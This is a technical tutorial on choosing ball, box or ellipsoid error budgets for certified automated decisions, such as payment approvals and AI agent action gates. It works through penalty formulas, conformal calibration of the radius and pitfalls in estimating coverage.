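# Ball, Box or Ellipsoid: Choosing the Shape of the Error Budget for Certified Automated Decisions

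## Acting only when every plausible error leaves the decision safe

An error budget is a set of errors that the input data of an automated decision may plausibly contain. The system's operator declares the set in advance, and the system acts on its own only when the action would be right under every error in the set. A person decides the other cases. The set is usually a ball, a box or an ellipsoid, and its shape affects how many decisions the system may make without help.

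Suppose a bank's payment system approves a payment when

100 × risk + 0.02 × spending ≤ 80,

where risk is a fraud model's score between 0 and 1, and spending is the customer's total over the past day in euros. A payment arrives with a risk of 0.40 and spending of 1,500 euros. The weighted score is 40 + 30 = 70, so on the face of the record the system should approve. But the risk score may be an hour old, and the spending total may lack the latest purchases, or include a foreign one that somebody converted at last week's rate. If the true risk is 0.45 and the true total 1,800 euros, the score is 45 + 36 = 81 and approval was a mistake.

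A field is one numerical entry of the record, and k is the number of fields (two here). The error e is the vector of differences between the true and observed values, which is (0.05, 300) in the bad case above. The rule has the form w·x ≤ b, with weights w, observed record x and threshold b. Its safety margin, b − w·x, is how far the observed record's score is below the threshold, which is 10 points for this payment. The penalty is the largest rise in score that any error in the budget can cause. A decision is certified when the margin is at least the penalty. If the budget allows both fields to be wrong by the amounts above at once, the penalty is 5 + 6 = 11 points, the margin is one point too small, and the payment goes to a reviewer.

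*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, preprint, July 2026) extends this setting to AI agents, programs in which a language model proposes actions based on data that software tools return. Its gate lets an action through only if the action is safe for every record in a declared neighbourhood of the one the tools returned. The paper mostly uses a ball, but one experiment compares it with a box and an ellipsoid at equal coverage. That experiment is the closest thing to direct evidence on the choice of shape.

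The records also hold categories, such as the source of a score, and the gate repeats the numerical test for each label that could plausibly be correct. In the paper's example, a credit check returns 0.46 and the budget allows a drift of 0.10, so the score could be as high as 0.56. That passes under the credit-check threshold of 0.60, but it would fail under the threshold of 0.52 that applies if the score really came from a sanctions screen, so the gate refers the case. Only the numerical part of the budget has a shape. With a single numerical field, as here, ball, box and ellipsoid are all the same interval, so the choice of shape matters only when there are two or more.

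Two papers propose rules similar to the act-or-refer pattern. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" for agents, who act inside it, ask at its edge, and escalate or abstain outside it. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) keeps a list of plausible states of the world (for example, a folder is still temporary, or it has since become shared) and lets an agent act only if the action is safe in all of them. In simulation, an agent that acted on the single most plausible state did something unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. Requiring safety in every retained state cut this to 2.5%, but the agent then acted in only 47.2% of episodes. Allowing it up to two simple checks per episode, such as reading a file's metadata, let it act in every episode, with 2.6% unsafe. The simulator always included the true state among the candidates, which somewhat favors the method.

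### What the budget guarantees

Coverage is the probability that a new error falls inside the budget. (Akewar and Ranjan's "commit coverage" is instead the share of cases in which the agent acts.) A certified action is safe for every error in the budget, so it can be unsafe only if the actual error falls outside the budget. At 95% coverage, such errors occur in at most 5% of cases.

*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) gives the general version: if a set contains the truth with probability 1 − α, the worst-case loss over that set is an upper bound on the actual loss with at least the same probability. When a safe default with loss C is always available and losses run from 0 to 1, acting only if the bound is at most C keeps the expected loss at or below C + α(1 − C). For example, if the default is a human review with a loss of 0.10 and α = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.145.

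False allows and certified autonomy measure how a budget performs. A false allow is a decision that the system certified and took although the true record made it unsafe. Certified autonomy is the share of decisions that the system may take itself because they pass the certificate. Both rates are hard to interpret without their denominators. The 5% above is a share of all cases, so out of 1,000 payments, about 50 will carry an error outside the budget. If the system certifies 400 payments, in the worst case all 50 are among them, and 12.5% of the approvals are false allows. Akewar and Ranjan count unsafe actions against all episodes, whereas Delattre and colleagues count false allows against certified decisions only, so their figures are not directly comparable.

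"Autonomy" has the same problem. Within a single paper, Delattre and colleagues use the term for both the certified share of all decisions and the certified share of decisions that are safe throughout the budget. On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of real card transactions, their exact test for written rules certifies 56.8% of all decisions. By the second definition it would score 100%, because an exact test certifies every decision that is safe throughout the budget.

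These error budgets are not meant to cover gross errors. In February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, was paying out 620,000 won in prizes and entered the unit as bitcoin. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Bithumb error sends 620,000 bitcoin to users* (2026), 620,000 bitcoin went out, about 15 times what the exchange held, when one bitcoin traded for some 98 million won. A budget wide enough to include an error of that size would certify almost no decisions. The remedy is a simple input check, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the system should have blocked any payout above the exchange's holdings. Delattre and colleagues' numerical budget likewise covers the errors that remain after range checks, unit conversion and plausibility filters.

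### Three shapes

The coverage argument works for a set of any shape. Andrews and Chen prove that considering only worst cases over sets with the required coverage loses essentially nothing, but they add that the result does not favour any particular set. The shape therefore has to be chosen on other grounds.

All three candidate shapes need a radius r. Two of them also need an error scale s_i for each field, which is the typical size of the error in that field.

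| Shape | Errors it contains | With two fields | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global ball | Euclidean length of e at most r | circle | r |
| Weighted box | \|e_i\| ≤ r·s_i in every field | rectangle | k scales and r |
| Diagonal ellipsoid | Σ(e_i/s_i)² ≤ r² | ellipse with its axes along the fields | k scales and r |

For a record of six fields that means one number for the ball and seven for either of the others. (Strictly six, since doubling every scale and halving r leaves the set as it was.)

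The names come from robust optimization, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst admissible data. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (2025) still uses "box" and "ellipsoidal" in this sense. *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization* (2016) gives the weighted versions and a full ellipsoid, whose axes need not line up with the fields. Specifying the full ellipsoid takes a symmetric k × k matrix, which means 21 numbers for six fields. The diagonal ellipsoid in that paper divides each squared error by d_i, so its d_i corresponds to s_i² here.

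The box includes corners that the ellipsoid leaves out. In the payment example, with scales of 0.05 and 300 euros and r = 1, the error (0.05, 300) puts both fields at their limits. This error is inside the box but outside the ellipse, because 1² + 1² = 2 is more than 1. The ellipse allows one field to be wrong by its full scale only if the other is exactly right. The largest rise in score is 11 points over the box, as found earlier, and √(5² + 6²), about 7.8, over the ellipse (by the dual norm, which gives the worst case of any linear rule). Since the margin is 10, the payment goes to a reviewer under the box but goes through under the ellipse, even though the rule, record, scales and r are the same.

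*Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022) calls the box the most conservative of the usual sets for this reason. This is right at equal r, since the box then contains the ellipsoid. But the box then also covers more errors, and a box with a smaller r could match the ellipsoid's coverage. Showing that the box is still more conservative at equal coverage would take further work.

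Which corners the budget should include depends on how the data go wrong. If a single outdated exchange rate feeds every money field in the record, those fields will all be off at once, and the corner is a realistic case. If the fields come from unrelated systems, several large errors in one record should be rare, and a budget that includes the corner guards against something that hardly happens. The box ignores correlation between the errors, an objection raised in the same work on limit loads, but so does the diagonal ellipsoid, because its axes cannot tilt.

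Another reason to use a box is that it requires little information. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) builds one from only an interval for each quantity, without any observations of how the quantities vary. If the data suppliers state a tolerance for each field and nobody has a record of past errors, those tolerances describe a box.

### Rescaling the fields already picks a shape

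The ball is useless in raw units because it allows the same size of error in every direction, although this uniformity makes it look neutral. A ball of radius 300 would let the risk score move by 300 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a ball of radius 0.05 would let the spending total be wrong by only five cents. The ball would also contain a different set of errors if spending were recorded in thousands of euros.

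People therefore divide each field by some constant c_i first, then draw a ball of radius r around the rescaled record. In the original units, that ball is the set of errors with Σ(e_i/c_i)² ≤ r², which is the formula for the diagonal ellipsoid with c_i in place of s_i. If the constants are proportional to the error scales, the two shapes are identical (with r adjusted to match). Otherwise, the ellipsoid's proportions depend on how the data was normalized, which may well have been done for another purpose.

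Usually the constant is the range of the field. Suppose the risk score keeps its range of 1 and the engineer takes daily spending to range up to 10,000 euros. A ball of radius 0.05 then allows errors of up to 0.05 in risk or up to 500 euros in spending. It contains the error (0.03, 400), because 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.05², and that error adds 3 + 8 = 11 points to the score, so the payment fails. If a colleague had capped the spending range at 2,000 euros, the same radius would allow spending errors of at most 100 euros. Even errors at both limits together would add only 5 + 2 = 7 points, and the payment would pass. The errors themselves are the same in both cases. A range describes how much customers spend in a day, which is poor evidence of how far a recorded total tends to be off.

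Delattre and colleagues normalize every numerical field before certifying anything. They map bounded quantities linearly to the interval from 0 to 1. They put long-tailed quantities, such as amounts and response times, on a logarithmic scale and then divide by a quantile or a standard deviation. Their standard radius of 0.10 applies to the normalized values, so for processor load it means 10 percentage points. They say this normalization makes one radius meaningful across such different fields. It does make a single radius usable, but the errors still differ in size between fields. On the IEEE-CIS transactions, they found a 95th-percentile error of 0.055 in one field and 0.019 in another, so a ball wide enough for the first is nearly three times as wide as necessary for the second.

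The logarithm also turns a fixed step into a fixed percentage in euros. If the normalized field is the natural logarithm of an amount, divided by 3, a step of 0.10 multiplies or divides the amount by about 1.35. An amount of 100 euros may then really be anything from 74 to 135, and one of 10,000 anything from about 7,400 to 13,500. In euros the ball becomes a lopsided region that grows with the amount, rather than an ellipsoid. This may suit a wrong exchange rate, whose effect is proportional, but it does not suit a missing purchase of 20 euros. A rule that is linear in euros also stops being linear in the logged field, which matters for any test that relies on linearity.

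The box and the diagonal ellipsoid don't depend on the choice of units, because each s_i is in the same unit as its field. If a field changes from euros to cents, s_i and the error both grow a hundredfold, so the set is unchanged. However, both shapes require estimates of k scales, which have to come from past records whose true values later became known.

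## The test each shape requires

A ball, box or ellipsoid contains infinitely many errors, but a linear rule can be tested against all of them at once. If the observed record is x and the error is e, the true record is x + e and its score is w·x + w·e. The error affects the score only through the single number w·e. The rule therefore holds for every error in the budget if it holds for the error with the largest w·e:

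w·x + (largest w·e in the budget) ≤ b.

That largest value is the penalty, and moving w·x to the other side turns the condition into margin ≥ penalty. The test passes exactly when no error in the budget can break the rule. When it fails, the calculation identifies an error that would break it, so a reviewer who receives a refused payment can see a specific plausible record on which approval would have been a mistake.

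The test is exact only for the declared budget, though. An error can fall outside the budget and still do no harm. For example, if the recorded spending is 1,000 euros too high, the true score is lower than the observed one and the payment is safer than it looked. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that covering the truth is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so a system that requires coverage may refuse more than it has to.

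### The three penalties

For the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer. It says that w·e is never more than the length of w times the length of e. The length of e is at most r, so

w·e ≤ r·√(Σw_i²).

The two sides are equal when e = r·w/√(Σw_i²), the error of length r that points in the same direction as w. This error is in the ball, so the bound is the true maximum. Delattre and colleagues use this argument to prove that their gate is exact.

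For the box, take the fields one at a time. Field i contributes w_i·e_i to the change in score, which is at most |w_i|·|e_i| and therefore at most r·s_i·|w_i|. Adding up the fields gives

w·e ≤ r·Σs_i|w_i|.

The worst case occurs when every field's error is at its limit in the harmful direction, so e_i is +r·s_i where the weight is positive and −r·s_i where it is negative.

The ellipsoid reduces to the ball. Measure each error in units of its own scale, u_i = e_i/s_i. The condition Σ(e_i/s_i)² ≤ r² then says that u lies in a ball of radius r, and w·e becomes Σ(s_i·w_i)·u_i. This is the ball problem with weights s_i·w_i, so the penalty is

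r·√(Σs_i²w_i²).

Converting back to the original units, the worst error is e_i = r·s_i²·w_i/√(Σs_j²w_j²), where the sum under the root runs over all fields.

The last two formulas both use the effect of field i, s_i·|w_i|, which is the number of points by which an error of one scale in that field can raise the score. The box adds the effects because a large error in one field doesn't limit the errors in the others. In the ellipsoid, the fields share one allowance, r², so an error in one field leaves less for the rest. The worst case uses most of the allowance on the fields with the largest effects. A field with half the effect of another gets a quarter as much of it.

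Suppose a rule has six fields, one with a cost of 10 points and five with a cost of 1 point each. With r = 1, the five minor fields raise the box penalty from 10 to 15, but they raise the ellipsoid penalty only from 10 to √105, about 10.2. If all six fields have a cost of 5 points, the box penalty is 30 and the ellipsoid penalty is about 12.2. That is the largest possible ratio for six fields, since with k fields the box penalty is never more than √k times the ellipsoid penalty at the same r.

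All three results follow one rule. Each budget is the set of errors whose size is at most r, where a norm defines "size": Euclidean length for the ball, the largest |e_i|/s_i for the box, and √(Σ(e_i/s_i)²) for the ellipsoid. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·u over all u of size at most 1. Multiplying every such u by r gives the whole budget, so

penalty = r × (dual norm of w).

Hölder's inequality, of which Cauchy–Schwarz is a special case, supplies the dual norm for the common shapes. The dual-norm rule also makes it easy to try others. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* describes a diamond-shaped set, Σ|e_i|/s_i ≤ r, in which one field can reach its limit only if all the others are exactly right. Its penalty is r times the highest cost. The paper also describes a compromise that lets at most Γ fields reach their limits together.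 For a whole number Γ, the penalty is r times the sum of the Γ highest costs, so Γ = k gives the box again. In the six-field rule with one dominant cost, the penalty would be 10 for the diamond and 11 for the compromise with Γ = 2.

The formulas come from robust optimization. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) laid much of the field's groundwork, with ellipsoids as the main case. *Robust Linear Optimization Under General Norms* (Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim, 2004) derived the form a linear program takes when an arbitrary norm defines the uncertainty set. A linear program chooses quantities to minimize a linear function subject to linear limits. In that setting a planner chooses x and its coefficients are uncertain, whereas here the weights are known and the record is uncertain. The maximization is the same because the order of the factors in w·x doesn't matter.

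### One payment under all three tests

The earlier payment, with a risk of 0.40 and spending of 1,500 euros, has a margin of 10 points. With the earlier scales and r = 1, errors in risk can reduce that margin by up to 5 points and errors in spending by up to 6. For the ball, rescaling by the earlier ranges of 1 for risk and 10,000 euros for spending changes the weights to 100 and 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, and the radius is 0.05.

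| Shape | Penalty | Worst error (risk; spending) | Worst score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global ball | 0.05·√(100² + 200²) = 11.2 | 0.022; 447 euros | 81.2 | reviewer |
| Weighted box | 5 + 6 = 11 | 0.05; 300 euros | 81 | reviewer |
| Diagonal ellipsoid | √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 | 0.032; 230 euros | 77.8 | approved |

Anyone can check a row by adding the worst error to the record and applying the rule. For the ellipsoid, the worst record has a risk of 0.432 and spending of 1,730 euros, which gives 43.2 + 34.6 = 77.8. Delattre and colleagues checked their software in much the same way. They generated 200 policies and 1,000 records for each, computed the worst point for every condition, and had Open Policy Agent, an independent engine for written policies, evaluate the policy at that point.

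Because spending has a range of 10,000 euros, the ball's worst case is mostly a spending error, and that error is larger than the box allows. The table compares the three budgets without matching their coverage, so it is not evidence that the ellipsoid is the better choice.

Dividing the margin by the penalty at r = 1 gives the largest radius at which the decision would still pass, which is 10/7.8 = 1.28 for the ellipsoid and 10/11 = 0.91 for the box. Bao and colleagues give a closed formula for the square of this radius for a linear condition and an ellipsoid of any orientation. Storing the radius with each decision lets an operator who later changes r see at once which past decisions would have gone the other way.

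### Several thresholds

Suppose the bank also caps daily spending at 1,900 euros. The cap is another linear rule, with a weight of 0 on risk and 1 on spending. The box and the ellipsoid both give it a penalty of 300 euros, which brings the spending figure to 1,800 euros, so the payment passes. The ball's penalty is 500 euros, which brings the figure to 2,000 euros, so the payment fails. The box and ellipsoid penalties are always equal at the same r for a rule that uses only one field, because only one term contributes to the penalty.

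The system tests each threshold against its own penalty and acts only if all of them pass. This is equivalent to testing them together, because all the thresholds hold under every error exactly when each threshold holds under every error. The worst error may well differ between thresholds. Under the ellipsoid, it is (0.032, 230) for the score and (0, 300) for the cap. Both are plausible errors, and either would make the approval wrong if it broke its threshold.

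A condition with an upper and a lower limit counts as two thresholds, with weights w and −w. All three shapes are symmetric, so the penalty is the same at both limits. If the permitted range is narrower than twice the penalty, no record can pass.

The argument works for conditions joined by "and" but fails for "or". Suppose the bank approves a payment if the risk is at most 0.50 or spending is at most 1,000 euros. A customer has a risk of 0.46 and spending of 760 euros. With the same scales as before, the true risk could be 0.51 and the true spending could be 1,060 euros. Neither condition is certain to hold, so testing them separately leads to a refusal.

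Breaking both conditions would take a risk error above 0.04 and a spending error above 240 euros, which is more than 0.8 of each scale. Since 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 is more than 1, the ellipsoid contains no such error. The payment is therefore safe throughout the ellipsoid, but the separate tests refuse it. Under the box, the refusal is correct because the error (0.05, 300) breaks both conditions. Separate tests of an "or" rule can thus send a safe case to a reviewer, but they never let an unsafe one through.

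Delattre and colleagues use their exact test only for policies in which each category has a finite list of linear conditions that must all hold. Their software checks this in the policy's source code. It reports any other policy as unsupported and passes it to a different method, so that nobody mistakes an approximation for an exact result.

### Alternative categories

An error in a category can change both the weights and the thresholds, so the gate repeats the numerical test for every plausible category. The test remains exact because the full budget pairs every listed category with every numerical error, and going through the list covers all the pairs. Delattre and colleagues' lists contained 8 to 18 combinations when they allowed one category error per record, and 24 to 109 when they allowed two.

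Checking the categories and the numbers separately, and acting if both checks pass, does not work. The earlier credit-check example, with a score of 0.46 and a possible error of 0.10, shows why.

- Changing only the number gives 0.56 ≤ 0.60, which passes.
- Changing only the category, to a sanctions screen, gives 0.46 ≤ 0.52, which also passes.
- Changing both gives 0.56 > 0.52, which fails.

The numerical check and the category check each use up some of the same margin, but neither accounts for the other. The payment example has the same problem if the threshold is 76 instead of 80 when the recipient's account is abroad, and the recorded country may be wrong. Under the ellipsoid, the payment's worst score of 77.8 passes at 80, and its observed score of 70 passes at 76. But the worst score fails at 76, so the payment that the ellipsoid had cleared now goes to a reviewer.

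Suppose the two separate checks use the same weights and have thresholds b and b − Δ, and let P be the penalty. Both checks pass for scores up to b − P or b − Δ, whichever is lower, while the joint test passes only up to b − Δ − P. Between these limits, the separate checks approve unsafe cases in a window of width min(Δ, P). For the credit check, the window runs from just above 0.42 up to 0.50. Delattre and colleagues prove this for a single field, and the same argument works for any number of fields if the penalty replaces the numerical error. A shape with a smaller penalty narrows the window only if that penalty is below Δ.

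On two real datasets, one of card transactions and one of processor loads, the share of records in the window followed min(Δ, error size) almost perfectly as Δ varied. The share was between 3.5% and 12% across most of the settings tested. Those figures depend on the rules, many of which the researchers wrote themselves, though they did find a rule of this type in existing French social-housing code, where income ceilings differ between zones by 5,029 to 34,543 euros. In a set of generated boundary cases, the joint test granted none of the 1,773 applications in the window. A gate that checked only the observed record granted all of them, which is true by definition because every case in the window looks safe as recorded. The researchers did not measure how common such rules are in deployed agent systems, and they found no documented example there when they searched.

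### Computing time

With k fields, computing the score w·x takes k multiplications. Each of the three penalties also takes a number of operations proportional to k, plus one square root for the ball and the ellipsoid. With c categories and m thresholds per category, the total is on the order of c × m × k. For 18 categories, five thresholds and six fields, that is 540 multiplications and a similar number of additions. A full ellipsoid with tilted axes would need on the order of k² operations per threshold, or 36 instead of 6, which is still very little computation.

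The system rarely needs to do even this much for each decision. The penalty depends on the weights, the scales and r but not on the record, so a bank can compute it once and subtract it from the threshold. Under the ellipsoid, the certified version of the payment rule is simply

100 × risk + 0.02 × spending ≤ 72.2.

The limit is 69 under the box and 68.8 under the ball. An existing rules engine can run any of these tests without new code. The system has to recompute the penalty for each record only if the scales vary between records, for example because older data gets a wider budget.

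For one fixed linear rule, the shape determines only how much to subtract from the threshold. Bao and colleagues describe a method that sets this margin directly from past data, without choosing a shape, and a bank with a single rule could do the same. The shape becomes important when one budget has to serve many rules with different weights, because it determines how the margin varies between them.

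An authorization gate can test an ellipsoid without solving for anything, because the agent has already proposed the action and the policy has fixed the weights. The square root in the test contains only known numbers. The idea that ellipsoids are computationally demanding comes from planning problems, where x is unknown. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that an ellipsoidal set turns a linear program into a conic quadratic program. Solvers can still handle this program efficiently, but it is no longer linear because x appears under the square root. A box produces absolute values instead, which a few extra variables make linear again.

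Delattre and colleagues measured less than one microsecond per decision for the exact ball test on a finance policy with nine category combinations. That policy compares a single field with a single limit, so the measurement is little help in predicting how the time grows with k. The whole gate took about 10 microseconds, while the language model needed about 2.5 seconds to generate its output. Even if the test took a hundred times longer, the delay would not be noticeable, so computing time is no reason to prefer one of the three shapes for a written linear rule.

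## Setting the three shapes to the same coverage

Comparing the shapes at the same radius is unfair. The ball's radius is a distance in normalized units, but the radius of the box and the ellipsoid is a multiple of the error scales. Even at the same multiple, the box covers more errors than the ellipsoid. If the errors in risk and spending are independent and normally distributed, with the scales as their standard deviations, the box with r = 1 contains 46.6% of errors and the ellipse 39.3%. With six such fields and r = 2, the figures are 75.6% and 32.3%.

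The usual solution is to give all three shapes the same coverage. The budgets then have the same upper limit on unsafe approvals, and any difference in certified autonomy comes from the shape. Delattre and colleagues compare the shapes this way on a policy with six numerical fields.

The actual failure rate can be well below that limit, since an error outside the budget may do no harm. *Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an investment example with a circular budget that covers 90% of outcomes. The loss stayed within its computed worst-case bound 98% of the time. A smaller circle with only 56% coverage kept the loss within its bound 90% of the time and lowered that bound from 1.93 to 1.25. The share of uncovered errors that are harmless depends on the shape and the rule, so two shapes with equal coverage can have different rates of false allows, and a comparison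 should report those rates too.

### The procedure

The operator needs past cases with both the observed record and the true one. For payments, the bank can wait for the late purchases to arrive, then recompute the spending total and rerun the fraud model on the complete data. Delattre and colleagues instead inject known faults into the software that assembles the records, so they already have the true values. They draw 4,000 samples per type of fault.

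Suppose the bank has 800 such cases. It splits them at random into 201 scale records, 199 radius records and 400 check records, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Estimate the error scale s_i of each field from the scale records, for example as the standard deviation of the errors.
2. Give each radius record a score, which is the radius at which the shape just contains that record's error.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as r, where α is the permitted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, this is the 190th.
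4. Count how many check records have a score of at most r.

The bank repeats steps 2 to 4 for each shape, using the same records. Each score is the size of the error in the norm that defines the shape. For example, suppose the error is 0.04 in risk and 150 euros in spending, and the scales are 0.05 and 300 euros. Dividing by the scales gives 0.8 and 0.5, so the box score is the larger of the two, 0.8, and the ellipsoid score is √(0.64 + 0.25), about 0.94. The ball score divides by the ranges instead, which are 1 and 10,000 euros, and is √(0.04² + 0.015²), about 0.043. The three scores are not comparable with one another, but the method uses only each score's rank among the 199 scores for its own shape.

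Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, follow the same order, fixing the shape on one part of the data and then setting its size on another. They suggest taking the shape from a covariance matrix. The full sample matrix gives the full ellipsoid, its diagonal gives the diagonal ellipsoid, and the identity matrix gives the ball. They also centre the set on the average of the first part. That could help with payments, since a total that lacks recent purchases is usually too low, and a budget centred on zero error uses half its width to cover totals that are too high. The bank could estimate the average shortfall from the scale records and add it to each observed total before applying the budget.

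The procedure needs at least 19 radius records for 95% coverage. With 18, the formula calls for the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe radius is infinite. An infinite radius certifies a decision only if no error in the budgeted fields can affect the rule. Bao, Min and colleagues include this case in their version by adding an infinite score to the list.

The rank is counted from the smallest score. Johnstone and Cox's *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* gives the right rank but describes it as a count from the largest. Anyone who followed that wording with 199 records would take the 10th smallest score and get a budget with about 5% coverage. Testing the budget on the check records would reveal the error at once.

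### Why the 190th score gives 95% coverage

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn past errors into sets with known coverage. This version is called split conformal because it estimates the shape and the size on separate data. The guarantee requires the 199 radius errors and the next error to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability fails if the distribution drifts or if a type of error appears that is missing from the past records.

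To prove this, we add the new error's score to the 199 others and sort all 200. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 places. Without ties, it is at most r exactly when it lands in one of the first 190, which has probability 190/200 = 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the budget is not much larger than it has to be.

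The proof doesn't require normal errors or independent fields. The older method requires normality and takes r from the chi-squared distribution, which gives √12.59, about 3.55, for an ellipsoid with six fields and 95% coverage. In simulations with 2 and 10 uncertain quantities, Johnstone and Cox found that the conformal ellipsoids came much closer to the intended coverage than the normality-based ones, even when the data were normal. But the resulting decisions had no lower worst-case costs. In two of the three scenarios, ignoring the uncertainty gave lower worst-case costs than using any of the ellipsoids.

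The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 199 records that the bank might have drawn. Hong and colleagues show that the true coverage of a radius set by rank follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 190 and 10. The coverage has a 90% chance of being between about 92% and 97%, and a 46% chance of being below 95%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that this particular budget covers at least 95% of errors has to use the 195th score instead of the 190th. That guarantee needs at least 59 radius records.

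On average 20 of the 400 check records will fall outside the budget, but because of this variation, anything from about 5 to 35 is compatible with a correct calibration. The check catches a unit error, a wrong rank or a change in the data source, but it can't distinguish 94% coverage from 96%. A single split is also weak evidence about which shape is better, because one shape's radius may come out low by chance and another's high. Delattre and colleagues repeated their comparison with five random seeds.

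Finally, the guarantee averages over all cases, but a gate acts only on some of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that coverage can be far below its nominal level among cases selected by a data-dependent rule. The payment gate is such a rule, since it approves payments with low recorded spending. Recorded spending can be low because purchases are missing, so errors may be larger among approved payments than among payments in general. The remedy in that work is to calibrate only on past cases that remain exchangeable with the new one after selection. This is awkward for a gate because the radius helps determine which cases the gate selects.

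### What a bad estimate of the scales costs

The radius r is set after the scales, so it compensates for mistakes in them. If all the scales are wrong by the same factor, r cancels the mistake completely. If one scale is wrong relative to the others, the budget changes, but r still adjusts to give 95% coverage. Hong and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for any shape computed from the first part of the data, and even for an arbitrary shape chosen without data.

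The drawback is in the penalty. Suppose the errors in risk and spending are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 300 euros, and the bank uses plenty of data to calibrate a box to 95% coverage.

| Spending scale used | r | Largest errors allowed (risk; spending) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 euros (correct) | 2.24 | 0.112; 671 euros | 24.6 points |
| 600 euros | 1.96 | 0.098; 1,176 euros | 33.3 points |
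| 150 euros | 3.92 | 0.196; 588 euros | 31.4 points |

All three boxes cover 95% of errors, but a payment with a margin of 28 points passes only under the correct scales. When the spending scale is too large, the budget includes errors in spending that almost never occur. When it is too small, r has to grow until the box covers the errors in spending, which also raises the limit on errors in risk.

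When data are scarce, a bank can shrink the set of scale records first, because a rough scale only reduces the number of certified decisions. If errors are normally distributed, 201 records give a standard deviation to within about 5%, which is far better than the factor of two in the table. If a field shows no errors in the scale records, its estimated scale is zero, and any later error in that field has an infinite score. Setting a small minimum scale prevents this.

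### Limits for each field separately

If the bank calibrates each of six fields separately, it sets each limit so that the field's error stays within it 95% of the time. When the errors are independent, all six are within their limits in only 0.95⁶, or about 73.5%, of cases. A bank that used these limits as a box would believe it had a 5% risk of an uncovered error when the risk was over 26%.

Joint coverage depends on how often the errors exceed their limits in the same record, which can't be determined from the limits alone. If all six errors always exceed their limits together, joint coverage is 95%. In the worst case, where no two errors exceed their limits in the same record, it is 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70%.

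The traditional fix is the Bonferroni correction, which Johnstone and Cox describe for joint prediction regions. It divides the permitted 5% error equally among the six fields, so each limit must hold in 99.17% of cases. Joint coverage is then at least 95% under any dependence. If the errors are independent, coverage is close to the target, since 0.9917⁶ is about 95.1%. If they always occur together, coverage is 99.17% when 95% was enough, which leads to unnecessary refusals. The correction also requires more data, because a conformal limit at 99.17% needs at least 119 radius records.

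The box score avoids both problems. It depends only on the worst field of each record, so one ranking sets all the limits and reflects how errors occur together in that data. With six independent normal errors, the limit for each field rises from 1.96 standard deviations to 2.63, which gives 95% joint coverage.

### Using the same records twice

The proof assumes that the procedure treats the new error exactly like the 199 others. This assumption fails if the bank also estimates the scales from the radius records, because those 199 errors then help determine the scales used to measure them, while the new error does not. The budget therefore fits the old errors a little too well, and the new one falls outside it more often than planned.

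The effect grows with the number of estimated quantities and shrinks with the number of records. If the errors are normal, it can be calculated exactly for a full ellipsoid in six fields, which has 21 numbers to estimate. When the same 199 records are used for the centre, the matrix and the scores, the squared score of a new error is on average about 5% higher than those of the records. With 19 records, it is about 80% higher. The effect is smaller for a diagonal ellipsoid, which has only six scales to estimate.

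It is easy to estimate the matrix from the wrong part of the data by mistake. Johnstone and Cox repeat the advice to use the first part, but the formula for their final uncertainty set uses the second part, which also sets the radius.

### Choosing the shape after seeing the results

Each of the three budgets has 95% coverage on its own, but an operator who calibrates all three and keeps the one that certifies the most decisions may get less. A shape certifies more decisions when its radius is smaller, and a radius that is small by luck has true coverage below 95%. Choosing the shape that certifies the most makes such a radius more likely. Counting the certified decisions on fresh payments doesn't help, because the count still depends on the same three radii. The problem arises only when the operator deploys the chosen shape with its old radius, so it doesn't affect a study that reports the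 results for all three shapes.

*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) describes this loss of coverage when someone picks the model with the narrowest prediction sets. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for any choice among several valid sets. With three shapes, the chosen budget misses the error in at most 3 × 5% = 15% of cases, because it can miss only when at least one of the three does. The actual loss is usually much smaller than this limit allows, because the three budgets overlap heavily and tend to miss the same errors.

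*Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper result for large samples. It studies a method that picks the candidate model whose decisions had the lowest average loss on the calibration data, and proves that this selection reduces coverage by at most an amount of the order of √(log m / n), where m is the number of candidates and n the number of calibration records. Quadrupling the number of records halves this bound, while going from 3 candidates to 300 only slightly more than doubles it.

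There are several remedies.

- **Choose the shape on the scale records.** The bank computes provisional radii there, picks a shape, and only then sets the final radius from the radius records. The result of Hong and colleagues covers this, because the shape is fixed before the second part of the data comes in. Liang and colleagues and Bao, Hu and colleagues both object that splitting leaves fewer records for calibration, which is costly when data are scarce. A bank that already sets scale records aside loses nothing more.
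- **Calibrate each shape more strictly.** If each of the three misses at most 5%/3 of errors, the operator may choose among them in any way and still have 95% coverage. With 199 radius records this means using the 197th score instead of the 190th, so all three budgets grow.
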